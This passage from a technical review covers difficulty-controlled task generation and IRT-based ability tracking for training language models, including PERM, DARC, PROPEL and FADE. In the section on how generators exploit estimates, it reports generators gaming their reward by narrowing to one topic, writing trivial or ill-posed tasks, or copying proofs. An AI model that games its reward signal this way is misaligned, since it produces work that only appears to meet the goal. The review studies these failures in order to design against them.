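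Tio and Varakantham tested PERM in Lunar Lander, where the learner lands a small craft and the generator sets gravity and wind, and in Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot crosses terrain described by eight settings. They compared it with PLR, PAIRED and random settings. In Lunar Lander, learners trained with PERM did better than those trained with the other three methods, both in training and on fixed test settings. This held even when they had trained PERM on a different learner's episodes and then frozen it. Results in Bipedal Walker were mixed, with PERM roughly matching PLR on two kinds of obstacle and PAIRED on the others. Tio and Varakantham suggest that PERM did less well there because its settings fix only ranges, such as the smallest and largest pit, and the simulator draws the actual terrain at random, whereas PLR can replay the exact terrain that proved useful.

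They also report that ability and difficulty together explain the reward almost perfectly, with an R-squared of 1.00 in Lunar Lander and 0.986 in Bipedal Walker. This is weak evidence, because the encoder receives the reward as input when it infers ability and difficulty. An encoder that set $\theta = r$ and $b = 0$ for every episode would also score 1.00 without learning anything about difficulty. Testing on held-out episodes doesn't help, since the encoder receives those rewards too. A real test would predict the next reward using ability inferred from earlier episodes and difficulty inferred from the settings alone.

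The same design blurs the separation between difficulty and ability that IRT is supposed to provide. PERM's difficulty estimate depends on the reward, so the same world can look harder after a bad episode than after a good one. PERM also allows difficulty to be a list of several numbers. In Bipedal Walker, that list probably encodes the eight settings themselves, which would explain their near-perfect recovery, since a single number couldn't preserve eight independent settings that accurately. The training results in Lunar Lander are better evidence for PERM than either fit statistic.

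### PERM with human learners

Tio, Ho and Varakantham (2023), in *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents and Humans With Difficulty-Conditioned Generators*, used PERM to teach people to play Jumper, a computer game in which a character crosses spiked paths. They trained PERM on 14,506 episodes from software agents, then froze it and used it to set the density of spikes and the unevenness of the ground in each level.

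The study had 230 participants. One group practised on ten levels from PERM, another on ten random levels, and a third had no practice. Each participant then had up to 15 tries at one unseen level. The PERM group needed 5.8 tries on average, the random group 7.17 and the unpractised group 8.2. The PERM group was also more likely to finish the level, but spent about a third longer on each try than the random group.

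Tio and colleagues report $p < 0.01$ for the comparison between PERM and random levels, but this seems inconsistent with their own figures. If the 230 people were split evenly into three groups, an ordinary t-test on the published means, with standard deviations of about 5 tries, gives a p-value of about 0.10. No other split of 230 people brings it below 0.01. PERM's advantage over no practice is better supported.

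The comparison is also confounded because PERM gave its group harder levels, with more spikes, throughout the training. People who practise on hard levels may do better on the test even if the levels aren't adapted to them. The study had no group that practised on a fixed set of equally hard levels, so it can't separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of difficulty.

### Questions written to order

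The usual approach is to put the requested difficulty in the language model's prompt and train the model to generate questions that match it, since the model can't generate a question from two or three settings alone.

*Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (Tomikawa and Uto, 2025) describes a way to generate reading-comprehension questions at a requested difficulty. Tomikawa and Uto started with RACE, a set of four-option questions written by English teachers. They built 77 small question-answering systems of varied ability, had them answer all 87,866 training questions, and used the answers to fit a Rasch difficulty to each question. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write a question when given a passage and a difficulty between −3 and 3.

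Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate questions but doesn't directly penalise it for missing the requested difficulty. Tomikawa and Uto therefore added direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Each pair consisted of the teacher's question whose difficulty matched the prompt, treated as the better output, and another question about the same passage. The training used fitted difficulties only for human-written questions.

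To check the results, they had the 77 systems answer the generated questions and estimated the difficulties again. For comparison, they prompted GPT-4.1 mini with 30 sets of example questions, without training it. The table gives the average difficulty achieved.

| Requested difficulty | Fine-tuning only | With preference optimisation | GPT-4.1 mini with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.25 | −1.89 | −1.22 |
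| 0 | 0.03 | 0.32 | −1.55 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.18 | −1.21 |

The difficulty of the fine-tuned model's questions changed in the requested direction, but by too little. A designer could partly correct for this without more training by requesting a difficulty of 1.6 to get about 1. This would not help with GPT-4.1 mini, whose questions were equally easy whatever difficulty the prompt requested.

Individual questions matched the requested difficulty less closely than the averages did. Even with preference optimisation, a question missed its requested difficulty by 1.07 logits on average, down from 1.41. For a learner whose ability equals the requested difficulty, a miss of that size means a pass rate of about 0.26 or 0.74 instead of 0.5, which is still close enough for most training groups to contain both successes and failures. The mean item information at the requested ability rose from 0.163 to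 0.186, and the maximum for a Rasch item is 0.25.

Some of the achieved difficulty may come from faulty questions. In the Rasch model, a system of median ability should answer a question of difficulty 2.18 correctly about 9% of the time, but guessing among four options would succeed 25% of the time. Systems that do worse than chance must be choosing a particular wrong option, either because it is misleadingly plausible or because the marked answer is wrong. A judge model found exactly one correct option in only 76% of the final generator's questions, compared with 91% of the teachers' questions.

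*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* goes a step further and rewards the generator for the difficulty of its own questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues wanted new questions for testing models, not for training them. Their difficulty predictor, which they calibrated on responses from 172 language models, labelled the questions used to fine-tune a generator. After that, reinforcement learning rewarded the generator according to

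$$-\,|\hat b(x) - b_{\text{target}}|,$$

where $\hat b(x)$ is the predicted difficulty of question $x$. For each request, the trained generator wrote 64 candidates and the predictor picked the closest. The average miss was 0.12 on training requests and 0.15 on test requests, nearly ten times smaller than with fine-tuning alone.

These misses are so small because the predictor also measured them. It had supplied the labels and the reward and had chosen the winner out of 64. Suppose that real difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate with the predictions at 0.5. Real difficulty would then typically differ from predicted difficulty by about 0.87, however closely the prediction matched the request. (The 0.5 is an illustration.)

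Truong and colleagues had 35 models answer 2,000 generated questions in the style of AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. For the eight models kept out of calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with abilities estimated from the original ones, so the two sets measure something similar. This correlation doesn't show that the generated questions had the difficulties requested.

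### Levels fixed by a frozen model

DARC brings requested difficulty into a training loop. Instead of IRT, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, use the pass rate of one frozen model. The generator receives a document and a target pass rate $\tau$ of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, for easy, medium or hard. It earns

$$1 - |\hat p(x) - \tau|,$$

where $\hat p(x)$ is the frozen model's measured pass rate, or −1 if a judge finds that the question has no basis in the document. The answer that counts as correct is a majority vote among eight attempts by a model that can read the document. The model whose pass rate counts can't.

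The model is frozen to give the generator a stable goal. In R-Zero, the generator targets a learner that keeps changing. Suppose the learner's ability is 0 and the questions have difficulty 0.3, so it passes 43% of them. The reward pushes the generator towards easier questions. If training then raises the learner's ability to 0.5, it passes 55% of the original questions, and the generator should have made them harder. Fan and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen in a Rasch-like model. Their proof covers a single update, so it doesn't show that the generator never catches up. But when they reran R-Zero, the questions from the fourth round were easier than those from the third for every version of the learner.

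In IRT terms, the frozen model is the only test-taker, and its ability is fixed. If that ability is 0, DARC's three difficulty levels lie at −1.39, 0 and 1.39 logits. Once the learner is two logits above the frozen model, it will pass about 65% of the "hard" questions, and the generator has no harder level. Guessing is also a problem because the learner answers with a letter. Fan and colleagues' example of a hard question has five options, so random guessing would achieve exactly the 20% success rate targeted for that level.

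Once the generator is trained, it writes up to 60,000 questions, and a new copy of the base model trains on them from easy to hard. Across nine benchmarks, the average score rose by 10.3 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 6.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 16.0 for OctoThinker-8B. DARC scored 2.0 to 2.4 points higher than *SPICE* (2025), which also draws its questions from documents but rewards the generator most for questions that the current learner answers correctly half the time. Fan and colleagues ran *SPICE* on the same documents, but the two methods also differ in how they obtain answers.

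Little of the gain comes from controlling difficulty. Trained only on easy questions, the four-billion-parameter model still gained 12.2 of its 13.6 points in mathematics and 4.8 of its 6.2 points in general reasoning. Training it to predict the next word of the documents gave 9.8 and 3.4 points. Ordering the questions from easy to hard mainly saved time. The learner reached a validation score of 0.7 after 24 steps, compared with 32 when the same questions came in random order.

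Every model that Fan and colleagues tested was most accurate on easy questions and least accurate on hard ones, so the order of difficulty was the same across models. A larger learner also gained almost as much from the small model's questions as from its own. One generator can therefore serve several learners, which is useful because training a generator takes a lot of compute. Training uses 20,000 documents, with eight questions per document and up to 16 answers per question, for a total of up to about 2.6 million answers if each document is used once.

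### Replacing rollouts with a probe

Rollouts on that scale are impractical for software tasks, where one attempt can take tens of minutes. PROPEL, the method Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, runs rollouts once and then uses a prediction to reward the generator.

An untrained generator first writes a pool of tasks, and a target model attempts each one eight times. A task counts as useful if the target solves it one, two or three times. Wolf and colleagues then train a probe, a small classifier, to recognise useful tasks. The probe's input is the internal activations of a frozen copy of the generator on each task, and it uses no activations from the target model. During reinforcement learning, the generator receives the probe's score as its reward for a valid task and a fixed penalty for an invalid one. Because the copy stays frozen, the generator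 can raise its score only by writing different tasks.

The probes were inaccurate, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on useful and useless tasks) between 0.59 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. They still roughly doubled the share of useful coding puzzles, from 10.1% to 20.0% for a three-billion-parameter target and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a seven-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, among problems with agreed answers, the shares rose from 24.7% to 41.9% and from 16.6% to 27.9%. Wolf and colleagues measured all of these shares with fresh rollouts, not with the probes' own predictions.

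For the smaller target, they also trained a generator on real pass rates. Thirty steps used 53,664 attempts and reached only 14.0%. PROPEL used 22,592 attempts, all before training began, and did better even though its probe is an inaccurate stand-in for real pass rates. This is probably because the real label is only yes or no. If 10% of tasks are useful, a group of eight has no useful task 43% of the time. Every valid task in that group then earns the same reward, while the probe's score would still rank those tasks.

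In the software experiments, the generator planted bugs in real programs, and the target, Qwen3.5-27B, tried to repair each one up to three times. The table covers programs the generator had not seen in training.

| Outcome of the repair attempts | Before training (61 bugs) | After training (148 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Always repaired | 72.1% | 19.6% |
| Sometimes repaired | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Never repaired | 18.0% | 60.8% |

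The share of useful bugs doubled, but about four-fifths of the shift away from easy bugs went to bugs that the target never repaired. The generator had learned to write harder bugs more than it had learned to match the requested difficulty. Three attempts are too few to show that the target can't repair a bug, since a bug with a 20% repair rate survives all three about half the time. The increase in useful bugs comes from a single training run and is only about twice its standard error.

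PROPEL's target model stays fixed instead of improving as a learner would. Under the Rasch model, tasks solved one to three times in eight lie between 0.5 and 1.9 logits above the target's ability. If a learner that starts at the same ability gains 1.5 logits, its pass rate on those tasks rises to between 39% and 73%, but the probe's reward for them stays the same. A probe that predicted difficulty $b$ instead of usefulness could stay in use, because the designer would only have to update the learner's ability and request a higher $b$.

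### How a generator exploits an estimate

A generator trained against a difficulty estimate will learn to produce tasks for which the estimate is wrong. For example, if the estimate comes from a predictor that relies on length, the generator can write longer questions that are no harder. The predictor's accuracy on the original questions is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the new ones.

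As training raised the probe's score for PROPEL's coding puzzles, the share of puzzles on a single topic, sorting and ordering, rose from 32% to 74%. Many of these puzzles scored well but were outside the useful range. Using the lower of two probes' scores helped only slightly.

Wolf and colleagues then fitted a second probe using the first probe's mistakes. Its negative examples were valid puzzles that the first probe had rated as useful but that the target solved too often or not at all, and its positive examples were known useful puzzles. In a new run, each valid puzzle received the lower of the two probes' scores. The table gives results for the three-billion-parameter target.

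| Reward for the generator | Useful puzzles | Puzzles on the commonest topic |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 10.1% | 31.8% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 73.5% |
| Lower score of two ordinary probes | 17.3% | 68.5% |
| Lower score of the original probe and the refitted one | 15.3% | 32.1% |

Refitting restored the variety and kept about half of the gain in useful puzzles, though this result comes from one run. Using the second probe as the only reward failed because the generator turned to trivial text-manipulation puzzles. The target solved 89% of them on every attempt, and only 1.8% were useful. The probe could identify which old puzzles to avoid, but its training data included none of the new easy ones.

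The same approach works for an IRT predictor. After each round, the designer gives the panel some of the tasks whose predicted difficulty is closest to the requested difficulty, along with some chosen at random. The designer then fits difficulties to the responses, using the anchor tasks to keep the scale fixed, and retrains the predictor on old and new tasks together. If the average gap between requested and fitted difficulty keeps growing between refits, the generator's tasks are changing faster than the predictor can adapt, and the rounds should be shorter.

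Real rollouts remove the predictor's errors, but the generator can still be rewarded for bad tasks. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that a reward for medium pass rates often leads the generator to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that only look difficult, so it gives no reward for a task that fails a validity check. Valid tasks can also be hard in ways that don't help the learner improve. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) gives the example of software tasks that need specialist knowledge the learner cannot acquire. It rewards the generator more when the update from a task points in the same direction as an update that would improve performance on validation tasks.

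The generator can also exploit that reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses a similar reward for theorem proving and compares each new task with proofs the learner has already found. The generator sees some of those proofs in its prompt and can learn to copy them. Giving more weight to novel tasks reduced the copying. With that change, the method used 40% fewer GPU-hours to cover as many theorems as a difficulty-based reward had covered after 150 rounds.

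### Rewards from a fitted IRT model

A limited search of the literature found no system that rewards a language-model generator based on either fitted discrimination or IRT difficulty refitted while the learner trains.

The parts of a system for generating tasks at a requested difficulty exist in separate projects. PERM refits its item response model as its learner trains, but the tasks it generates are settings for simulated worlds. Xu and colleagues rate language models by the fitted difficulty of the problems the models write, but don't train the models on those ratings. Truong and colleagues reward a generator for predicted difficulty, but calibrate the predictor only once.

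In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) also calibrate difficulty once. They fitted Rasch difficulties to 2,000 mathematics questions using answers from 35 language models, then trained a ranker to predict from the text which of two questions is harder. A rewriting model's reward rose with the ranker's confidence that the new version was harder than the original, and a second reward was based on checking the answer. After faulty rewrites were filtered out, the new versions of two competition exams lowered models' scores by an average of 21.73%. The method rewards harder questions but does not target a particular difficulty, and its purpose is to make benchmarks harder.

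One plausible reason for the gap is the number of attempts required. Wolf and colleagues' comparison run scored about 6,700 tasks with eight attempts per task. Scoring the same tasks with a panel of ten models, with eight attempts per model on each task, would have required about 537,000 attempts.

Fitted discrimination would be a riskier reward than fitted difficulty. The highest estimates from a small panel are often flukes, and the reward would reinforce the generator for producing them. The generator could also raise fitted discrimination by writing questions about a fact or format that only the strongest models on the panel happen to have learned. Such questions separate strong from weak models very well but may teach the learner nothing. Until someone tests such a reward, it is safer to use discrimination to filter measurement tasks, and to check the selected tasks on a fresh set of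 models.

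## Tracking ability while the learner trains

The learner's ability changes with every update, and measuring it again takes many rollouts. Many training systems therefore reuse the learner's past attempts and keep a running average of each task's pass rate.

### Why separate averages fail

After each visit to a task, a common kind of running average $m$ becomes

$$m \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,m + \alpha r,$$

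where $r$ is the pass rate on that visit. A large $\alpha$ gives the average a short memory, and a small one gives it a long memory. Neither works well while the learner is improving.

Suppose two tasks differ in difficulty by 0.4 logits, and the learner attempts each one eight times per visit and gains 0.2 logits between visits. On the next visit, its true pass rates will be 0.73 and 0.65. Estimates from the last visit alone will average 0.69 and 0.60, close to the true rates, but with only eight rollouts per task they put the tasks in the wrong order 26% of the time and tie them another 19%. A plain average over the last ten visits gets the order wrong only about 10% of the time, but its values will average 0.48 and 0.39, which makes both tasks look much harder than they are.

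In a large pool, the learner also returns to each problem rarely, about once every 586 steps with 150,000 problems and 256 per batch. *FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) tracked pass rates through one GRPO run on such a pool. The overall level of the pass rates stopped correlating with earlier values within about 100 steps, while the order of difficulty within a subject stayed correlated for hundreds of steps.

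One remedy is to discard old answers at intervals. *CurES* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts the right and wrong answers to each problem. It splits the pool into 15 parts, trains on each for ten steps, and starts each part's counts with four new rollouts per problem. No count includes answers more than ten steps old, but with roughly 10,000 problems in each part, the initial rollouts add about 40,000 for every 82,000 used in training.

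### Re-estimating ability between epochs

IRT suggests a remedy that takes less work. If the task difficulties stay fixed, only the learner's ability needs re-estimating, and an attempt at any task helps to estimate it.

Lalor and Yu (2020), in *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation*, introduced this idea under the name DDaCLAE. They calibrated the training examples in advance, using the responses of many small neural networks. Before each epoch (one pass through the training data), the learner answered a sample of 1,000 examples. Under the Rasch model, the best ability estimate $\hat\theta$ is the one at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number:

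$$\sum_i \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat\theta-b_i)}} = \text{number correct}.$$

The learner then trained on every example with $b \le \hat\theta$, meaning those it had at least an even chance of getting right. If its estimated ability fell, the training set shrank.

DDaCLAE gave the best accuracy on five of six language-understanding tasks when the learner was a small network trained from scratch, but on only two when the learner was BERT, a pretrained model. In the other five combinations of task and learner, a fixed schedule based on the same IRT difficulties did best. The calibrated difficulties therefore helped more reliably than the ability estimates did.

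Meng and colleagues kept the selection rule in their 2024 method, PUDF, and ran into a trap. A learner with low initial ability gets few examples, so it improves little, so it gets few examples in the next epoch too. Their solution is to add 0.1 to the ability whenever it has failed to rise for two epochs. That keeps training going, but the adjusted number is no longer a measurement. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, PUDF raised average accuracy by about 0.9 points for each of three pretrained models and cut training time nearly in half. (They treat the calibration as a one-off cost.)

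Both methods include all the easy examples. In *ZPD Detector*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead select the examples with the highest $p(1-p)$, again for supervised fine-tuning on fixed datasets. They base each example's difficulty on the learner's own loss rather than on a panel. The loss measures how improbable the reference answer is under the learner's predictions. If the learner answers wrongly but its loss is below average, they raise the difficulty to the average. They then rescale the losses, treat them as Rasch difficulties, and estimate the learner's ability from its right and wrong answers.

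Qwen3-8B scored 90.98 when trained on a selected 10% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 90.43 on the full set and 89.84 on a random 10%. But it scored 88.93 when trained on 15% selected the same way, so a lead of one point may be noise. Mistral-7B scored 48.29 with the selected 10% and 57.01 with the full set. On a set of medical questions, repeating the selection during training did better than selecting once.

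The rescaling makes ZPD Detector's ability estimate hard to interpret. Its unit isn't based on response data, and if a designer recomputes and rescales the losses after some training, the new estimate isn't comparable with the old one. All three methods also describe the learner with a single number.

### FADE: fast abilities and slow difficulties

FADE addresses these problems for reinforcement learning, where the learner changes at every step. It needs no separate test, because it uses the rollouts that training produces anyway. The model for problem $i$ at step $t$ is

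$$\ln\frac{p_{i,t}}{1-p_{i,t}} = \mathbf z_i\cdot\boldsymbol\theta_t - b_i.$$

Here $\boldsymbol\theta_t$ is a list of 32 abilities, one per skill, and $\mathbf z_i$ is a list of 32 loadings that determine how much each skill counts for this problem. The dot means multiplying each ability by its loading and adding up the products. The intercept $b_i$ is the part of the problem's difficulty that the skills don't explain. With a single skill and a loading of 1 for every problem, this is the Rasch model.

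The loadings stay fixed throughout training. To get them, Duncun and colleagues run every problem through a frozen embedding model, find the 32 directions in which the embeddings vary most, and rescale them to have equal spread. So the "skills" are patterns in the wording of problems and needn't match anything a mathematician would call a skill.

In FADE, abilities change faster than intercepts. Before each step, FADE multiplies every ability by 0.82 and adds some uncertainty, so without new evidence an ability would halve in three or four steps. An intercept changes only when the learner attempts that problem, and each attempt discounts the earlier evidence by 1.5%. Elo ratings also adjust both sides after a result, but basic Elo multiplies the gap between the actual and expected result by a fixed number, while FADE's multiplier depends on how uncertain each estimate is.

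### One update in numbers

The following example uses FADE's default starting values but only one skill, with a loading of 1 for every problem. Ability starts at 0 with a variance of 0.5. The problem has average length, so its intercept starts at 0, with a variance of 1.

1. **Prediction.** The expected ability is $0.82 \times 0 = 0$, and its variance is $0.82^2 \times 0.5 + 0.015 = 0.35$. The problem's predicted logit is therefore 0, with a variance of $0.35 + 1 = 1.35$, and the predicted pass rate is 0.5. In general, for a predicted logit $\hat\mu$ with variance $s^2$, FADE converts $\hat\mu/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$ to a pass rate, which pulls uncertain predictions towards one half. With this variance, a logit of 1 gives 0.69 instead of 0.73.

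2. **Weighting.** The learner passes six of its eight attempts. FADE turns this result into a single measurement of the logit, using the weight
$$\omega = \frac{n}{2|\hat\mu|}\tanh\frac{|\hat\mu|}{2},$$
where $n$ is the number of attempts. At $\hat\mu = 0$ the weight is $n/4$, here 2. The measured logit is the number of passes minus $n/2$, divided by $\omega$, which gives $(6-4)/2 = 1$. Its variance is $1/\omega = 0.5$. Eight passes out of eight would count as a logit of 2, where the raw formula gives infinity. A problem with a predicted pass rate of 95% would get a weight of only 1.2, so results on very easy or very hard problems move the abilities less.

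3. **Ability.** The measurement is one logit above the prediction. The ability moves by its share of the total uncertainty, $0.35/(0.35+1+0.5) = 0.19$, and so rises to 0.19.

4. **Intercept.** The precision of the intercept (one divided by its variance) becomes $0.985 \times 1 + 2 = 2.985$. The new measurement supplies $2/2.985$, or 67%, of that. With the ability now at 0.19, a measured logit of 1 implies an intercept of −0.81, and 67% of the way there is −0.54.

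5. **Selection score.** FADE then ranks candidates for the next step by their chance of producing a mixed group, plus a bonus for uncertainty.

One good result on one problem mostly changes the estimate of that problem's difficulty, because that estimate was less certain than the ability estimate. If all 256 problems in the batch give the same result, the ability estimate rises to 0.98 and each intercept falls by only 0.01. The predicted pass rate on a problem the learner has never attempted then rises from 0.50 to 0.66, whereas a separate average for that problem would not have changed.

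With 32 skills, the arithmetic is the same, except that the variance becomes a 32-by-32 covariance matrix, which also records how errors in the different ability estimates are correlated. Each update takes about half a millisecond.

The weight in step 2 comes from Pólya–Gamma augmentation, which gives each problem an extra random quantity $\omega$ because pass-or-fail results don't combine neatly with a normal distribution. For any given value of $\omega$, the results are equivalent to one normal measurement, and the ability update is exact. Since $\omega$ is unknown, FADE uses its mean, which makes the update approximate. Step 4 adds a second approximation by treating the new ability as certain. In the one-problem example, this leaves the intercept with a variance of 0.34, where a joint calculation gives 0.46, so FADE's estimate for a problem is overconfident after one visit.

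The selection score can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. In the example, the chance of a mixed group of eight at a pass rate of 0.5 is 0.99, and the bonus adds 0.30, for a total of 1.29. Averaging the chance of a mixed group over the uncertainty in the logit would lower it to about 0.88, since the pass rate may turn out to be near 0 or 1. The bonus instead raises the score to encourage trying unfamiliar problems, and Duncun and colleagues describe it in their appendix as optimistic.

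A larger concern is that FADE's abilities cannot represent an equal gain on every problem. The example gave every problem a loading of 1, but FADE centres the embeddings first, so each skill's loadings average zero across the pool, and so does $\mathbf z_i\cdot\boldsymbol\theta$ for any $\boldsymbol\theta$. If the learner gains one logit on every problem, only the intercepts can change to reflect it, one visited problem at a time. The estimated difficulties therefore fall as the learner improves, and the predictions for unvisited problems stay out of date. Adding one more loading, fixed at 1 for every problem, would correct this.

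### Results on a fixed pool

Duncun and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 150,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. They report a budget of 1.44 million rollouts per run, although the settings they list (450 steps, 256 problems per step and an average of eight rollouts per problem) give 0.92 million.

A test of the predictions alone replayed an ordinary GRPO run and compared each method's predicted pass rates with the results of eight new rollouts on 2,048 problems. The Brier score is the mean squared error of such predictions, so lower is better. On the Qwen model, FADE scored 0.118, and three trackers based on each problem's history scored 0.153 to 0.164. The rank correlation with the rollout results was 0.82 for FADE and 0.61 to 0.69 for the others. FADE's lead was largest in the first epoch, when most problems had been visited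 once or not at all, with a rank correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.34 to 0.46 for the others.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Probing each problem with eight new rollouts scored 0.073, but the mean squared difference between two independent sets of eight rollouts should be at most 0.0625. The scores must therefore include another source of error, which presumably affects all the methods.

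The training experiments used FADE in four existing schedulers, which are methods for choosing which problems to attempt or how many rollouts to give each. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.8 to 2.9 points higher for Qwen and 1.3 to 1.8 points higher for Llama than with each scheduler's own estimator. The averages varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points across three random seeds. FADE's advantage over the best other tracker tested in each scheduler was 0.6 to 1.5 points. Some of that advantage may come from the selection score rather than better estimates, because with most of the schedulers FADE used its own score to rank problems or allot rollouts.

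They also removed parts of FADE one at a time. The table gives results for Qwen. The last column is the benchmark average with GVM, a scheduler that gives more rollouts to problems with uncertain outcomes.

| Version | Brier score | Rank correlation | Accuracy with GVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FADE | 0.118 | 0.82 | 45.5 |
| Same memory for abilities and intercepts | 0.142 | 0.74 | 43.9 |
| No skills | 0.161 | 0.65 | 43.4 |
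| Random loadings | 0.158 | 0.66 | 43.5 |
| No intercepts | 0.139 | 0.71 | 44.1 |
| Equal weights in step 2 | 0.129 | 0.79 | 44.7 |

Without skills, FADE tracks each problem separately, and its Brier score is similar to those of the other trackers that do so. Random loadings are hardly better than none, so the benefit comes from the information in the text and not merely from having more parameters. The second row supports the two-speed model, though that test set both retention rates to 0.90, which gave the abilities a longer memory and the intercepts a shorter one. In a separate test, accuracy dropped sharply once the intercepts' rate fell below 0.92, so most of the loss in the second row probably comes from losing information about how hard individual problems are.

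The learner's algebra ability rose steeply in the first 150 steps, while its geometry ability rose more slowly. A model with a single ability parameter would have overestimated progress in geometry.

### Sharing results between similar problems

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation*, also use the text to share results between problems, but they don't separate ability from difficulty. They link each problem to others with similar embeddings and sort the linked problems into 320 groups. Each group has a single success rate, updated by rollouts on any of its problems. Problems can move between groups as results come in, but linked problems tend to stay together. For a problem the learner has already attempted, the estimate is halfway between the group's rate and the problem's own past average.

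Both studies used NuminaMath problems and the same two models, and both compared their method with direct probing. The table gives the results for Qwen. The error measures differ, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Brier score (Duncun and colleagues) | Mean absolute error (Liu and colleagues) | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing before every step | 0.073 | 0.055 | 43–45 |
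| Probing before training | 0.127 | 0.135 | 28–30 |
| FADE | 0.118 | – | 0.06 |
| Graph | – | 0.183 | 0.12 |
| VIP, a tracker based on past rollouts | 0.160 | 0.184 | 0.04–0.05 |

Probing before every step is by far the most accurate method, but it takes several hundred times as much computation as either method of sharing. Over the whole run, the graph's average error is no lower than VIP's. It is lower early on (0.290 against 0.373), when VIP has no history to use, and the graph's estimates correlate far better with the reference (0.836 against 0.423). Liu and colleagues calculate the correlation over batches of 256 problems, so it may reflect differences in difficulty between batches more than between individual problems.

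The trade-off between short and long memory also applies to groups. In a variant of the graph method, only recent rollouts counted towards each group's rate. This reduced the average error from 0.183 to 0.127 but also lowered the correlation from 0.836 to 0.712. Liu and colleagues kept the long memory because schedulers mostly need the order of the tasks. A loop that requests tasks at a particular pass rate also needs the pass rates themselves to be accurate, which is an argument for giving ability and difficulty separate memories.

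No experiment compares FADE with the graph directly. When added to the same three schedulers, the graph raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard benchmark, by 1.4 to 2.8 points, and FADE raised it by 2.2 to 3.3. These gains come from separate studies with somewhat different baselines, so the difference is weak evidence that FADE works better.

The graph depends heavily on the embedding. Liu and colleagues instruct the embedding model to capture difficulty as well as meaning. Without that instruction, the average error on Qwen rose from 0.183 to 0.309, and with MiniLM, an older general-purpose embedding model, it was 0.326. FADE's Brier score rose only from 0.118 to 0.131 with MiniLM, perhaps because each problem's intercept can correct a poor prediction from the text.

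### When every task is new

These results all come from fixed task pools. In a loop that generates its own tasks, the learner may attempt a task in only one round, leaving little data to estimate the task's intercept. A new task's initial intercept is based only on its length and has a standard deviation of one logit. If the predicted pass rate is 0.5, true pass rates from 0.27 to 0.73 are within one standard deviation.

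FADE's training runs were closer to this situation than they seem. By either version of the rollout budget, the learner made between 115,000 and 180,000 visits to 150,000 problems, or about one each on average, though the schedulers returned to some problems more than others. Much of the gain must therefore have come from sharing results between problems, which is also what could help with new tasks. The row without intercepts shows roughly how well the method predicts when only the text distinguishes one problem from another, with a Brier score of 0.139 and a rank correlation of 0.71.

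A designer can also get better starting intercepts from a difficulty predictor. If the loop filters its tasks with rollouts, as R-Zero does, those results can set the intercepts too. Ten attempts at a task near the learner's level reduce the uncertainty in its intercept from 1 logit to about 0.54. The filter's pass rates go out of date as the learner trains. Tracking ability would keep them current, because each batch of rollouts would also update the predictions for tasks not yet trained on.

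New tasks also remove the fixed points on the scale. If the tasks get harder as fast as the learner improves, and every new intercept starts near zero, the tracker shows no progress. In a fixed pool, repeated tasks prevent this as long as their intercepts stay constant. A self-generating loop needs anchor tasks in some of its batches, or difficulties calibrated by a panel.

Another problem is that the 32 directions in FADE's embeddings describe how the original problems vary, but a generator may produce tasks that differ in some other way. Such a task has loadings close to zero, so the tracker predicts a pass rate near one half whatever the learner's abilities are. Because a pass rate of one half earns nearly the highest selection score, a scheduler would favour the tasks about which the tracker has the least information, including nonsensical ones. Duncun and colleagues also warn that, even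 among familiar kinds of task, a short puzzle can be difficult in ways its wording doesn't reveal.

As a safeguard, the designer can measure how much of each new task's embedding lies outside the 32 directions, and use rollouts instead of predictions where that share is large. If many tasks fail this check, the designer can recompute the directions with the new tasks included. The old ability estimates then no longer apply, but a few batches are enough to replace them because ability estimates depend mostly on recent batches. The designer also has to re-estimate the intercepts of any tasks still in use.

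Before relying on the tracker in such a loop, a designer can save its predictions for each new batch and compare them with the rollouts that follow. The comparison should include a baseline that predicts the previous batch's average pass rate for every task. If the tracker predicts no better than this baseline, the embeddings carry too little information about the generator's tasks, and the designer only needs to measure overall ability from the loop's anchors.

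## How adaptive selection distorts the scale

A training loop often uses the same noisy results to choose its tasks and to estimate their difficulty. Some of the tasks it keeps only looked suitable by chance, so their recorded pass rates are wrong in a predictable direction. If the loop also updates its ratings after every attempt and uses them to pick the next task, the errors can build up and stretch the scale.

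### Filters keep lucky results

Suppose the learner's true pass rate on a task is 0.10, and a filter like DAPO's drops any group of eight rollouts that all fail or all pass. A group for this task survives the filter 57% of the time. Nearly all the dropped groups are complete failures, so the surviving groups contain almost every success. Their average observed pass rate is $0.10/0.57$, or about 0.18, which makes the task look 0.65 logits easier than it is. Easy tasks look harder than they are, and one with a true pass rate of 0.90 averages about 0.82 in its surviving groups. The filter therefore makes the range of difficulties look narrower than it is.

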